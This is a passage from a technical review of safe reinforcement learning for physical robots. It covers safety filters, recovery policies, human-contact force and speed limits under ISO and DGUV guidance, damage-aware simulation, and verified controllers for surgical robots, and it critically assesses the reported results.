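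The count of zero leaves out the random episodes at the start, which ended whenever the machine broke a limit. Those episodes would be the dangerous part on a real robot. Dalal and colleagues argue that many industrial systems already have suitable records and a cautious backup controller that takes over near a limit. That is plausible for a data centre's cooling system but less so for a new humanoid robot.

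The layer also predicts only one step ahead. A cart that moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop. If the layer first reacts 5 centimetres from the wall, the cart will hit it even under full braking. In the tests, the researchers set the limits slightly inside the real walls to leave room for braking, and designers of a heavier or faster machine would have to leave more.

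Engineers can't judge how safe a filter is from its prediction error alone. When Dalal and colleagues collected the training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, instead of varying the actions, the network predicted more accurately but the filter protected the machine less well. The network apparently learned more from varied actions about the situations that matter near a limit.

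### Allowing only safe directions

*Control on the constraint manifold* redefines the policy's output so that the policy can't command a forbidden movement. The policy chooses only how to move within the constraint manifold, which is the set of positions that satisfy the limits.

If a tool has to stay on a tabletop, the policy controls its motion across the surface, and a formula gives the joint speeds that keep its height constant. The policy has no output that would press the tool into the table.

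To keep a robot from hitting a wall, the formula can limit its speed towards the wall in proportion to the remaining distance. If the limit is 2 metres per second for each metre of distance, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from half a metre away but at only 0.1 metres per second from 5 centimetres. At fifty control steps a second, it covers at most 4% of the remaining distance in each step, so it never reaches the wall. It can still move freely along the wall.

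In theory, the policy can explore at random within these directions without breaking a limit. Engineers need an exact formula for each limit and for how the joints affect it, and the motors have to follow the commanded speeds closely. If a wall is 2 centimetres closer than in the formula, the robot will drive into it.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

A robot that has started to tip over often needs a whole series of corrections. *Recovery RL* therefore trains a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, which tries only to avoid violations. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each proposed action and decides which of the two policies acts. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic to satisfy

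risk = *c* + (1 − *c*) × γ × expected risk at the next step

where *c* is 1 if the robot is breaking a limit now and 0 otherwise. The number γ makes distant violations count for less. With γ = 0.8, a violation that is certain to happen in five steps gives a risk of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and one in six steps gives 0.26. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over five steps before the violation.

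The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations, then continue learning alongside the task policy. Whenever the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the training record pairs the outcome with the action the task policy had proposed. Without this pairing, the task policy could not learn what its proposals lead to. When the researchers left it out, the robot rarely completed its task.

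An earlier method, SQRL, samples actions from a single policy until a safety critic rates one as safe enough. This helps only if the policy has some chance of producing a safe action, which may not be true once the robot is in a dangerous state.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with SQRL, the Lagrangian method and three other approaches on six simulated tasks. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. However, it completed a task with a moving obstacle less often than the best of the other methods, a loss the ratio does not show.

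The researchers also trained Recovery RL on a da Vinci surgical robot for research, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The policy's only input was small camera images. Over three runs, Recovery RL had about three times as many successes per violation as the better of the two other methods tested on the robot, the Lagrangian method and a policy without any limits. To prepare the critic, the researchers had deliberately steered the robot towards the obstacles, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations.

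None of the violations on the surgical robot happened while the recovery policy was active, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. In a simulated task where the robot had to pull out a block without toppling the blocks next to it, the recovery policy was already active during more than 95% of violations, so it was either too weak or had taken over too late. A better recovery policy would have helped only in the simulated task.

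In 2022, a Google team published a similar scheme for legged robots. According to Daneshmand and colleagues, it uses a model of the robot to determine when to switch to a recovery policy, and it penalises the policy being trained when the recovery policy takes over.

### SafeExplorer

PPO is meant to learn from actions that the current policy chose. If a recovery policy chose some of the actions, PPO attributes their results to the wrong policy. SafeExplorer, published in July 2026, skips the recovery policy's steps when it adjusts the main policy, but still counts their consequences towards the main policy's earlier actions. It also trains the main policy to copy the recovery policy, but only from successful recoveries.

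The recovery policy takes over when the robot strays too far from its upright posture. For the Go1, the distance is

*D* = √((height − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch²)

with the height in metres and the angles in radians. A Go1 at a height of 0.26 metres with a pitch of 0.15 has a distance of about 0.16. Early in training the threshold is 0.05, so the recovery policy takes over. By the end it has grown to 0.20, and the main policy keeps control.

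Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method ten times, entirely in simulation. The table shows the average number of falls in a whole training run.

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Google's method, adapted | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
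| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, including falls while training the recovery policy | 183 | 18,589 | 6,299 |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with PPO. It earned the highest reward on the Ant and the Go1, and about as much as PPO on Half-Cheetah. The two adapted methods kept only the original rules for recording recovery steps. They left out Recovery RL's safety critic and the Google team's switching rule, so their poor results are weak evidence of how the originals would perform.

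The recovery policies also fell while they were learning. Counting those falls reduces the factors to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. On the Ant, CPO then has far fewer falls, 838 against 18,589, although its robot earned less than half the reward.

Daneshmand and colleagues reply that recovery training can take place where falls do little damage, in a simulator or a protective rig. The burden of recovery training is also spread over more runs if a laboratory reuses the same recovery policy, and over 40 training runs the factors rise back to 200, 29 and 18. The argument is reasonable, but a recovery policy trained in a simulator has its own sim-to-real gap, and it has to work when the robot is hardest to control.

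Even the lowest figures would be hard on a real machine. The Go1 fell 830 times in a training run that corresponds to about 44 hours of operation, or roughly once every three minutes. Daneshmand and colleagues don't claim that the method is ready for training robots from scratch on hardware.

### When the recovery policy is poor

Daneshmand and colleagues used a fourth simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, to compare three recovery policies. They first tested the policies on 200 states from which an unassisted robot almost always fell within about 20 steps. A policy's *catch rate* was the share of these states from which it brought the robot back to safety. They then trained the walker with each recovery policy in turn, keeping everything else the same.

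| Catch rate of the recovery policy | Falls during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best recovery policy cut falls to about a quarter of the number without help, but it also reduced the reward by 25%. The other two policies tripled the falls and left the walker unable to learn its task, even though both had rescued more than half of the robots in the advance test. With the policy that had rescued 72%, the walker fell about every 67 steps, compared with every 211 without help.

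One likely reason is that the recovery policy took over whenever the walker strayed from upright, including many times when the walker would have recovered without it. Each takeover carried some risk of a fall and cut short the main policy's practice.

The rule for switching can fail too. With an earlier measure of distance, 61% of the falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never took over. During training, the threshold had grown past about 0.55, the largest distance a collapsing walker reached. The 97% policy prevented few falls because the robot hardly ever used it.

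The walker also came to depend on the recovery policy. When the researchers switched it off after training, the best version earned a reward of 260 instead of 636. The Go1 fell in about 39% of its ten-second test episodes without it. Results measured with the recovery policy on therefore do not show how well a robot will walk if a laboratory removes the policy before deployment.

Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the catch rate before training begins, because the recovery policy's training score didn't predict these results. The test is easy to run in simulation, but on hardware someone would have to bring a robot to the brink of falling 200 times.

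### Limits or overrides

An override is usually the better starting point for learning on a physical robot. Controllers trained with Lagrangian methods or stochastic termination learn which actions are unsafe mostly by taking them, which is fine in a simulator but expensive in a laboratory. But every learned override described here also needed violations beforehand, from random actions, deliberate collisions or falls during recovery training. An override gives designers more control over when and where the damage happens, but it may not reduce the total damage.

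For a policy that learns in simulation, setting limits during training is simpler than overriding unsafe actions. The simulator already measures torque and acceleration, so no separate model of danger is needed, and the finished policy runs without extra parts that could fail. On the G1 robot, limits during training were enough to steady the arms under conditions it hadn't encountered in training.

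Both approaches can reduce performance. DeCap's reward for following the requested speed was 10% lower than with the simplest penalty, and the walker's reward fell by 25% with the best recovery policy. But an override can also improve performance when violations would otherwise keep ending the task early, as it did for the spaceship.

Training under limits and overriding unsafe actions differ most in how they fail. If designers set a poor limit, the policy learns the wrong behaviour, and they have a good chance of noticing it in ordinary tests. A filter with a faulty model can fail without warning. The surgical robot's safety critic, for example, left the task policy in control every time a violation occurred. A poor recovery policy can also do more harm than having no recovery policy.

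Designers can train under limits and then keep a filter on the robot for the rare cases that training missed. For tasks in which a good recovery policy is hard to learn, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the safety critic could call a human supervisor instead. With their settings for the surgical robot, the critic's threshold corresponds to a violation that is certain to happen in about five steps. At fifty steps a second, that is a tenth of a second, so a person could help only if the robot is slow or can safely stop and wait.

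## Contact tests with robot arms and hands

If a robot arm hits a person's hand in mid-air, the hand gives way and the force lasts a fraction of a second. Safety engineers call this *transient contact*. If the hand is lying on a table, it can't move away, and the arm squeezes it for as long as the motor keeps pushing, which is called *quasi-static contact*. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot manufacturer Universal Robots compares the two to a bump and a clamp, and says that people can withstand a very hard bump.

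The risk of injury also depends on the shape of the part that touches the person. Nelson Shea asks whether a robot too weak to hurt anyone is still acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. A blade concentrates force on a small area, so even a low force produces high pressure. A wide, padded part causes little pressure, but a strong push from it can still injure deeper tissue or knock the person over. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German Social Accident Insurance, therefore requires a robot to stay within both a pressure limit and a force limit.

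### Limits based on pain

The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It covers 29 places on the body and sets the limits at the onset of pain, so it doesn't allow even slight injuries. According to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, the specification gives absolute limits for clamping and multiplies them by a factor for bumps.

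Another DGUV report describes these limits as preliminary, because they rest on a literature survey and nobody had verified them in experiments with people. This criticism applies more to the force limits than to the pressure limits, some of which came from a study of 100 people. To get better values, researchers used a pendulum and a pressing instrument to apply bumps and clamping loads to more than 100 people. Fraunhofer IFF used the results to calculate new limits for all 29 places.

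The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot installations, now also includes the rules for these robots. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* says the new edition consolidates the formerly separate specification. The final draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2024), has one section on limiting power and force and another on verifying the limits for the body. But the old specification is still on sale, and ISO (2025) says the new standard complements it.

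The new standard doesn't apply where the public has access. It also excludes medical and healthcare uses, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025). The DGUV guidance excludes household, service and medical robots. Neither document therefore covers a learned controller in a home or an operating theatre.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

When an arm hits a body part, the body part compresses like a spring. The force peaks when the spring has absorbed all the energy of the collision:

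½ × *m* × *v*² = *F*² / (2 × *k*), so *v* = *F* / √(*m* × *k*)

Here *v* is the highest permitted speed, *F* is the permitted force and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The effective mass, *m*, is the mass that the collision brings to rest. If the body part can't move, *m* is the arm's effective mass. If it can, *m* is smaller, because the arm and the body part share the change in motion: 1/*m* = 1/(effective mass of arm) + 1/(mass of body part).

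DGUV lists a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for hands and fingers, 25 for the chest and 150 for the skull. The other figures in the table are illustrative round numbers: a permitted force of 150 newtons, an arm of 10 kg, a hand of 0.5 kg and an upper body of 40 kg.

| Contact | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand held against a table | 75 | 10 | 0.17 |
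| Hand free to move | 75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Chest of a standing person | 25 | 8 | 0.34 |

The real limits for the last two cases would be higher, because the specification permits more force in a bump than in a clamp.

The hand on the table compresses by 2 millimetres, and the force peaks about 18 milliseconds after contact. A policy that runs at fifty steps a second receives new readings every 20 milliseconds, so the peak may be over before the policy can react. The arm therefore has to be slow before it touches anything. The formula covers only the impact. If the policy's target lies beyond the hand, the PD controller keeps pushing after the impact, so the motor force needs a separate limit.

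### A speed limit in training

A designer could put a simulated hand with the right stiffness in the robot's workspace and treat any contact force above 150 newtons as a violation. It would be simpler to limit the arm's speed near the hand to 0.17 metres per second and train with stochastic termination. If the penalty started at 70% of the limit, as in DeCap, the arm would begin to lose future reward at 0.12 metres per second.

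An arm trained this way would probably be gentler, but it couldn't be certified on the basis of its training. Under the DGUV guidance, testers may count a limit on force or speed only if it is a recognised safety function, built to a standard for controls that keep protecting people after a single fault. They have to switch off all other limits or assume the worst possible force, speed and range. A neural network's learned tendency to move slowly isn't a recognised safety function, so even if the policy had never exceeded 0.1 metres per second, they would have to test the arm at the highest speed that its certified speed monitor allows.

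The guidance also relies on the robot taking predictable paths. An engineer plans the robot's movements to keep it away from people's heads, then measures a few likely contacts on the finished system, including its tool and the part it carries. A learned policy may take a different path each time, so it is harder to choose which contacts to measure. The guidance calls for new measurements after a program change, and retraining the policy would presumably count as such a change.

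These measurements use a fixed instrument with a spring and padding in place of the body part. COVR (2021), a test protocol for crushing contact, also checks the force and pressure that the actual robot applies. The instrument only approximates a body. IFA, which developed a conversion table for these tests, notes that the instrument's spring sometimes differs in stiffness from the body part it represents.

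A learned policy could still run under a certified monitor that stops the arm at the limit. Training under the same limit would then have the more modest benefit of reducing how often the monitor has to stop the arm.

### Learning to press gently

A robot can learn by trial and error on objects without risking injury to people. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) trained a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 20 motors that pull on tendons. The hand earned 1 point for pressing a block with more than 5 newtons of force.

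They decided against a low torque limit, because some tasks need a strong push for a moment. Instead, they penalised impact, which they defined as the increase in force from one control step to the next. For an increase of *m* newtons at a fingertip,

penalty = *m* / (1 + e^(2 × (2 − *m*)))

The controller loses about 5 points if the force jumps from 0 to 5 newtons in one step. If the force rises by 1 newton per step instead, the controller loses only 0.6 points in total, and the five steps take a quarter of a second at twenty steps a second. The 1-point reward therefore outweighs the penalty only when the press is gentle.

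But an untrained hand is likely to hit the block hard many times before it learns to press it gently. In simulation, when Huang and colleagues added only the penalty, the hand learned to avoid touching anything. Without the penalty, it learned the task quickly but with strong impacts.

A reward for curiosity solved this. Five neural networks learned to predict the impact penalty, and the controller received a bonus when their predictions were wrong. The bonus shrank as the penalty grew, which encouraged light touches but not hard blows. The controller then learned as fast as it had without the penalty, and the hand pressed gently. A bonus for surprising movements in general didn't work, because the hand tried out unusual postures and seldom touched the block.

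In a harder task, the block "broke" if the impact exceeded 3 newtons. Breaking it ended the attempt and deducted 0.5 points, while success earned 5. With only these rewards, the hand broke the block a few times and then avoided the block. Adding the impact penalty helped in this task, and the curiosity bonus helped further. The penalty probably helped because it grows gradually with impact, whereas the breaking rule gives the same result for a light touch and an impact just under 3 newtons.

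The combination of penalty and curiosity also worked best on the real hand, in three training runs of about 21 minutes each. The real block was made of foam, so the 3-newton limit was only a rule for ending the attempt. The researchers also rescaled the fingertip readings to match the simulated sensors, so it is unclear how closely the forces correspond to real newtons.

The penalty discourages bumps much more than it discourages clamping. If the force rises by 0.1 newtons per step, the hand can reach 20 newtons in ten seconds with a total penalty of about 0.4 points, and holding that force adds nothing to the penalty. Huang and colleagues suggest that the same approach could reduce total force instead.

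### SLAC

In *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025), a robot learns cautious movements in a crude simulator before it learns any task. The robot is a Tiago, which has wheels and two arms, and each of its actions consists of 17 numbers. Each simulated scene took less than 20 minutes to build and contained only a table or a whiteboard, without the rubbish or pen marks that the real robot would have to clear away.

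In the simulator, the robot learns behaviours that change different things separately, such as where its camera points or whether its hand touches the board. The reward also includes four safety penalties:

- 0.01 times the squared size of the action
- 0.1 times the squared change in the action
- 0.2 for a collision
- 0.05 for excess force

The last two are flat penalties, so a force slightly over the limit receives the same penalty as one far above it. The collision penalty isn't especially large. The robot receives the same penalty for changing all 17 numbers by about 0.34 in one step.

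On the real robot, a new policy chooses among 1,024 combinations of these behaviours, each lasting 50 control steps. The network that turns the choice into motor commands no longer changes. The robot therefore explores by trying different combinations of practised movements instead of sending random commands to its joints. It still loses reward for collisions and large contact forces.

Hu and colleagues trained it on four tasks, for 50 minutes or about 600 choices each. They compared it with SERL, which learns from scratch on the real robot, and RLPD, which also uses data from practising the task in simulation. The table shows successes in ten attempts after training and the number of unsafe events during training.

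| Task | SLAC successes | SLAC unsafe | SERL successes | SERL unsafe | RLPD successes | RLPD unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a mark off a whiteboard | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 34 |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 8 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 2 | 37 |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 26 |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 33 |

Over the four tasks, SLAC had 5 unsafe events, SERL had 45 and RLPD had 130. SLAC averaged one every 40 minutes, and RLPD one every minute and a half. Practising in simulation isn't enough by itself to prevent unsafe events, since RLPD did worse than the method that started from scratch. RLPD may have reached the board or table more often and so had more chances to hit it.

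These results are strong evidence that the whole approach makes early learning less rough, but they don't isolate the effect of the safety penalties, because SLAC also makes slower decisions than SERL and RLPD and uses a different learning algorithm. Hu and colleagues count an event as unsafe when the robot violates a safety constraint, but they don't define the constraints precisely or report how hard the robot hit anything, so an event could be a light knock or a blow that would bruise someone.

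### A health score for objects

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds damage to two existing household simulators. Every tracked object, including the robot, starts with 100 points of health and loses some when a force, temperature or amount of liquid exceeds its threshold.

For mechanical damage, the program splits each contact force into two parts. The part along the line of the object's acceleration counts as impact, and the rest counts as sustained load, such as squeezing. At each simulator step,

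health lost = Λ × max(0, α × impact force + β × sustained force − threshold)

The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force, and Λ sets how quickly it breaks once the load passes the threshold. The developers set these values by hand:

| Object | α (impact) | β (sustained) | Threshold (N) | Λ (health lost per newton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
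| Bottle of beer | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Bottle of wine | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 |

An impact of 15 newtons leaves a wineglass undamaged, but one of 16 destroys it. A plate loses half its health at 55 newtons and all of it at 60. The robot loses 6 points per step under a sustained load of 100 newtons, but a pure impact would have to exceed 7,000 newtons to damage it. These settings give a policy almost no incentive to protect the robot from impacts. Some other values also look arbitrary, such as a beer bottle being as fragile as a wineglass.

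Heat and liquid work the same way. A laptop, for example, loses 5 points per step for each simulated drop touching it beyond the first 20. The heat model covers dangers such as flames and hot surfaces, but not heat from a robot's motors.

### Training with the damage penalty

Balaji and colleagues train a policy on the task reward minus a multiple of the health that objects lose. They count an attempt as a *safe completion* if the robot does the task and every object keeps more than 95 points of health.

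In their clearest experiment, a simulated robot learned from scratch to put a plate on a counter. The task reward depended on how close the plate was to its destination, and the robot learned to drop the plate because that was the fastest way to get it down. Almost none of its attempts were safe. With the damage penalty, it put the plate down gently and completed the task safely in more than 80% of its attempts.

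In another experiment, a policy trained to imitate 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations moved a cup of water near a laptop. It always finished the task, but safely only 20% of the time. After 30,000 steps of reinforcement learning with the damage penalty, it finished safely every time.

The improvement was smaller when the robot had to put a cereal box on a shelf with fragile objects. Safe completions rose from 13% to 33%. The policy was again trained by imitation, but here reinforcement learning changed only the random numbers from which the policy generates its movements, so the robot was limited to movements the policy could already produce. If each version had 30 attempts, as in the paper's imitation experiments, safe completions rose from 4 to 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

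All three experiments took place in simulation and used the same damage model for both the penalty and the final score. They show that a policy can learn to score well on that model, but not that it would break fewer real plates.

### Checks against real damage

Balaji and colleagues also tested two policies on a real Franka arm, but both were trained by imitation. One learned from demonstrations recorded without damage feedback. The other learned from a mixed set of demonstrations, from which the researchers had removed every episode in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy made ten attempts at shelving the cereal box and ten at pouring water.

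Unsafe behaviour fell from 75% of attempts to 15%, and safe completions rose from 5% to 65%. This is good evidence that the damage model can be used to select careful demonstrations and that the resulting careful behaviour transfers to a real arm. It is only indirect evidence about the damage penalty in reinforcement learning, because neither policy was trained with that penalty.

The test also didn't check the force thresholds. The researchers counted an attempt as unsafe if the robot knocked over a fragile object or spilled water on a laptop, and they didn't measure the force at which anything broke. A policy that keeps its distance from the bottles would do well whether a real bottle breaks at 15 newtons or at 500. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the model is approximate but argue that their results show it is accurate enough. This argument is reasonable for avoiding spills and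 toppled bottles, but they report no comparison with real breakage to support it for contact forces.

Without such a comparison, even a large amount of simulated damage is hard to interpret. Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, a robot model from NVIDIA that follows instructions using camera images. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but only 4% were free of recorded damage. The robot may have been forcing the door, or the damage thresholds may be so strict that an ordinary pull exceeds them.

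The simulated forces are also uncertain. By the formula for the speed limit, a contact four times as stiff produces twice the peak force at the same speed. If the simulator's contacts are softer than real ones, a policy can stay below a correct force threshold in simulation and exceed it on a real object.

In this model, loads below the threshold do no damage, however often they occur, so it can't predict gradual wear such as the gear fatigue in Leo. It is better suited to comparing policies under the same rules and to exposing shortcuts such as the dropped plate.

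Researchers could check the thresholds for glasses and plates cheaply by pressing and dropping real ones until they break. Testing robot parts would take longer, as *ROBEL*'s year of motor records suggests. In 2019, Huang and colleagues wrote that an impact penalty should ideally reflect the probability of damage, but they didn't have enough data to estimate it.

None of the 32 tasks in OopsieVerse tracks damage to a person. A designer could add a human hand and use the permitted force as its damage threshold, but the damage formula ignores the area of contact, so a fingertip and a knife edge pressing with the same force would do the same simulated damage.

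## Surgical robots in simulation and on the bench

In robotic keyhole surgery, a surgeon at a console moves two handles, and robot arms repeat the movements with thin instruments inside the patient. The best-known system is Intuitive's da Vinci. Laboratories use the da Vinci Research Kit, a version that researchers can program.

A learned controller could take over a small, repetitive part of an operation, such as holding tissue aside. Surgeons now have to keep switching between the robot's arms to do this, or coordinate with an assistant. Pore, Corsi and colleagues argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) that this switching and coordination increases both the surgeon's mental workload and the risk of tissue damage.

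### Hazards inside the body

A controller that pulls too hard can tear tissue. But soft tissue has to be under tension to cut well, as Qian and Ren (2023) explain in their review *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics*. The safe force therefore has both a lower and an upper limit, which depend on the tissue.

An instrument can also hit a blood vessel, a nerve or the spine on its way to the target. Designers try to prevent this by defining a workspace that the tip may not leave. The workspace protects the patient only if its boundaries are in the right place and the robot tracks the tip accurately.

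The robot's motors sit outside the body and move the instrument through cables, which stretch and rub, so the motor angles don't give the exact position of the instrument's tip. If the tip can be 2 millimetres off and a nerve lies 3 millimetres from the planned path, only 1 millimetre is left for all other errors. In *LS3*, Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe the research kit as delicate and relatively imprecise, and give this as a reason to study safe learning on it.

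### Malfunctions with a surgeon in control

Records from ordinary robotic surgery give some idea of how serious a malfunction can be. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) public database of medical device incidents. A later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, gives the study's totals as 10,624 reports from about 1.75 million operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

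The most common specific failure, in 14.7% of reports, was a burnt or broken piece of an instrument falling into the patient. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5%, unintended activation of an instrument for 8.6%, and system or software errors for 5.0%. In 7.3% of cases, the surgeon had to finish the operation without the robot.

Unintended activation, with roughly 900 reports, is the closest of these to a wrong action by a learned controller. But surgeons were operating the robots, so the figures are not evidence of how often a learned controller would fail.

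The reports are also weak evidence about causes. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a report means that a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file reports, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. This means that somebody suspected the device in each of the 144 deaths, and that many of the malfunctions were near misses.

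A newer count covers only hip replacements. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports from 2017 to 2021, which described 546 events. Of those events, 304 (55.7%) were hardware failures during the operation.

### How close learned control is to patients

That September, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Researchers had shown that a robot could complete a complex procedure, but they had tested it on experimental tissue. The commercial news that month was Intuitive's European clearance for force feedback on the da Vinci 5, a feature for the surgeon at the console.

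In *SSP*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026) credit SRT-H, a 2025 system that takes instructions in ordinary language, with a perfect success rate. SRT-H was trained by imitation, so this result isn't evidence about reinforcement-learned controllers. The reinforcement-learning experiments described below took place in simulators and on laboratory benches.

### Checking a tissue-retraction policy

Pore and colleagues simulated part of an operation to remove a kidney tumour. The tumour lies under a layer of fat, which the robot has to grasp and lift away. At each step, the policy moves the tip of the instrument by half a millimetre, or not at all, in each of three directions. It receives the tip's position and distance from the target. The researchers assume that the positions of the organs are known from scans taken before the operation.

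The reward decreases as the distance to the target increases. In one version, the robot also loses 1 point for each step in which the tip is outside the workspace or the arm touches an organ. Without this penalty, the reward for a step is always between −1 and 0, so the penalty is as large as that whole range.

Test runs can't rule out a dangerous action in a situation they didn't cover. Pore and colleagues therefore also used *formal verification*, which checks a network's output for every input in a range without running the robot. They wrote eleven rules, each covering one side of the workspace while the robot either approaches the fat or lifts it. Each rule requires the network to score a safe move above an unsafe one for every input in the range.

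The program finds the lowest and highest possible score for each move by calculating the range of possible values at each layer of the network. For example, if an input lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the network multiplies it by −2, the result must lie between −0.8 and −0.4.

Suppose the unsafe move can score from 0.1 to 0.6 and the safe one from 0.5 to 0.9. Because these ranges overlap, the program splits the input range in half and recalculates the scores for each half. In the first half, the unsafe move might score at most 0.4 and the safe one at least 0.5. In the second, the unsafe move might score at most 0.6 and the safe one at least 0.7. The safe move then scores higher throughout both halves, which proves the rule. If the unsafe move scores higher in some parts of the input range, the program calculates what share of the range those parts make up, which is called the *violation rate*.

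The table shows the rates for four of the rules and the average over all eleven. The half-trained policy had completed about 400 of 800 rounds of training with the penalty.

| Limit | No penalty | Penalty, half-trained | Penalty, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side towards the spine, approaching | 91.4% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| Lower *z* limit, approaching | 61.5% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Upper *z* limit, approaching | 29.8% | 100% | 0% |
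| Lower *y* limit, lifting | 75.0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 27.02% | 39.31% | 3.07% |

The penalty reduced the average by a factor of nine, with almost no loss in task performance. On average, the robot exposed 41% of the tumour's surface with the penalty and 42% without it. But the first average counts every limit equally, which makes it a poor measure of danger. The fully trained policy still selected an unsafe move in nearly a quarter of the range next to the spine, where a collision could do severe harm. Pore and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the more important limits.

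Halfway through training, the average violation rate was higher than with no penalty. A laboratory that stopped training early because the robot already reached the tumour could end up with a more dangerous policy.

A policy trained on only the first three limits had a violation rate of zero on the side towards the spine but 100% at the upper *z* limit, which the designers hadn't penalised it for crossing. The policy may have avoided one boundary by crossing another.

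Pore and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of breaking a rule. This is true only if the robot enters the dangerous part of the range no more often than that part's share of the whole range. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the robot rarely reached the states where the policy fails, which is reassuring, but only for the patient simulated. The proof also covers only the policy's preferred action, so a policy that still chooses partly at random could occasionally pick an unsafe one.

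None of the eleven rules limits how hard the robot pulls, so a policy could satisfy all of them and still tear the fat. The penalty also does not cover contact with the soft tissue near the tumour, because the researchers were concerned with hard structures such as the ribs and spine.

### A filter with a mathematical guarantee

Hu, Guan and colleagues leave the policy as it is and add a safety filter between it and the robot. The designers mark a no-go zone, such as a sphere around a blood vessel, and define a safety margin:

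*b* = (distance from the centre)² − (radius)²

The margin is positive outside the sphere and zero on its surface. The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's command that satisfies

rate of change of *b* ≥ −γ × *b*

where γ is a number that the designers choose. Take a sphere with a radius of 40 millimetres and γ = 10. When the tip is 10 millimetres from the surface, it may approach at up to 9 centimetres per second. At 1 millimetre, it may approach at only 1 centimetre per second. This type of filter is called a *control barrier function*.

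The filter uses a neural network to predict how a command will move the tip. The researchers train the network on 100 demonstrations of each task and record its largest prediction error. The filter then subtracts this error from the speed limit. If the prediction of the tip's speed can be wrong by 2 centimetres per second, the limit at 10 millimetres drops from 9 to 7 centimetres per second. At 1 millimetre, the filter makes the tip back away. A second rule keeps the robot close to positions from the demonstrations, where the predictions should be reliable.

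Hu, Guan and colleagues prove that a robot that starts outside the no-go zone never enters it, whichever policy it runs. They tested this in simulation on four tasks: moving to a needle, retrieving gauze, picking up a needle and moving a block between pegs. The table shows the results for a cylindrical zone, with each figure based on 60 runs. A safe success means that the robot finished the task without entering the zone. The learned controller was trained by reinforcement learning with guidance from demonstrations.

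| Task | Learned: collisions without filter | Learned: collisions with filter | Learned: safe successes with filter | Imitation-trained: collisions with filter | Imitation-trained: safe successes with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach needle | 50% | 0% | 100% | 12% | 50% |
| Retrieve gauze | 72% | 0% | 68% | 18% | 20% |
| Pick up needle | 98% | 0% | 87% | 5% | 12% |
| Move block | 57% | 0% | 65% | 10% | 65% |

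The filter prevented collisions in all 480 runs of the learned controller, including those with a spherical zone to avoid. The robot still failed many tasks. It picked up the needle in 62% of runs with the spherical zone, compared with 94% with no zone.

The collisions with the imitation-trained policy call the guarantee into question, because the proof covers any policy and there would have been no collisions if its assumptions had held. A conventional path follower also collided in 17% of runs on the first task despite the filter. The paper cites positive average safety margins as confirmation that the robot stayed within its boundaries, but an average over many runs can be positive even if the robot entered the zone in some of them.

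The proof holds only if the prediction error stays below the largest error measured. Staying near the demonstrations makes a larger error less likely but doesn't rule it out. The proof also assumes the filter acts continuously, but a real controller acts in steps and with a delay. Hu, Guan and colleagues warn that a high γ lets the tip approach so fast that it may have no room left to correct for delays or prediction errors. In their tests, raising γ from 5 to 25 halved the average margin.

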